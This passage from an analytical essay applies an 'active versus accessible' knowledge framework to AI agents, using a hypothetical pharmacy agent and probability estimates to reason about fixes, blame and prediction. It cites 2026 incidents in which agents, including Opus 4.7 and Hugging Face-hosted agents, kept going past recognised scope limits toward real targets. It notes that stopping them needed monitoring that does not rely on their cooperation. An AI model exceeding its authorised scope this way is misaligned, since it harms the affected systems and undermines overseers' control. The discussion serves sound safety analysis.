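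Accessibility also helps to determine whether a particular repair will work. Suppose the pharmacy runs each order twice and holds it if the danger becomes active in either run. The usually reliable agent misses the danger in 22% of variants, so if its misses were independent, it would miss the danger twice in only about 5%. But its misses are concentrated in long queues. Allowing for this, the figure is

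$$0.8 \times 0.075^2 + 0.2 \times 0.8^2 \approx 0.13$$

or 13%. Shortening the queue that the agent sees would probably help more than a second run. The agent with a blind spot would still miss the danger twice in about 83% of variants, and needs a different remedy.

The active requirement is the most useful one for DeepMind's broader choice between ordinary safety engineering and defences against an untrusted insider. Anthropic thinks its models probably would not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope. A clearer statement would have done less to stop the Hugging Face agents that had already recognised the limits and gone past them. Stopping those agents required barriers and monitoring that did not depend on their cooperation.

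**Assigning blame.** If it makes sense to blame an AI agent at all, the active requirement is again the best guide to whether it acted knowingly, as long as the relevant period includes the decision and not just the final step. An agent that had a fact within reach but not active is more like a careless person than a defiant one. The agent's accessibility score may matter more for blaming people. If the pharmacy had seen the results for long queues and still let the agent handle such queues unsupervised, the pharmacy would have knowingly taken the risk. Anthropic took a similar view of its own position and said it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

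**Predicting future conduct.** Whether a fact was active on one occasion is a poor guide to what the agent will do on the next. Accessibility is a better guide because it is a rate across occasions, but a prediction must also account for what the agent does once the fact is active. Elga and Rayo likewise say that an access table predicts actions only in combination with the agent's desires.

Let $A$ be the proportion of similar orders on which the danger becomes active, and $g$ the proportion of those that the agent approves anyway. If it approves every order on which the danger stays inactive, its overall approval rate is

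$$(1 - A) + A\,g$$

Suppose the agent with a blind spot has an $A$ of 9% and a $g$ of 5%. It will approve about 91% of dangerous orders, only slightly fewer than an indifferent agent that always represents the danger and approves 97% anyway. But if the pharmacy adds a reminder that makes the danger active every time, approvals by the agent with a blind spot should fall to 5%, while the indifferent agent's will stay at 97%.

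The 2026 incidents provide little basis for such predictions. Opus 4.7 carried on in all four of its runs after recognising a real target. If the runs were independent, even a model that stopped half the time would have a 1 in 16 chance of carrying on in all four. The research model stopped in its only run, which is compatible with almost any rate of stopping, and Anthropic cautions against drawing conclusions from the comparison.

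METR's August investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced their behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to cover both, as well as whether the developer's planned fixes would remove the cause. Answering those questions about the Hugging Face attack would probably require running the model again, which OpenAI would have to allow.
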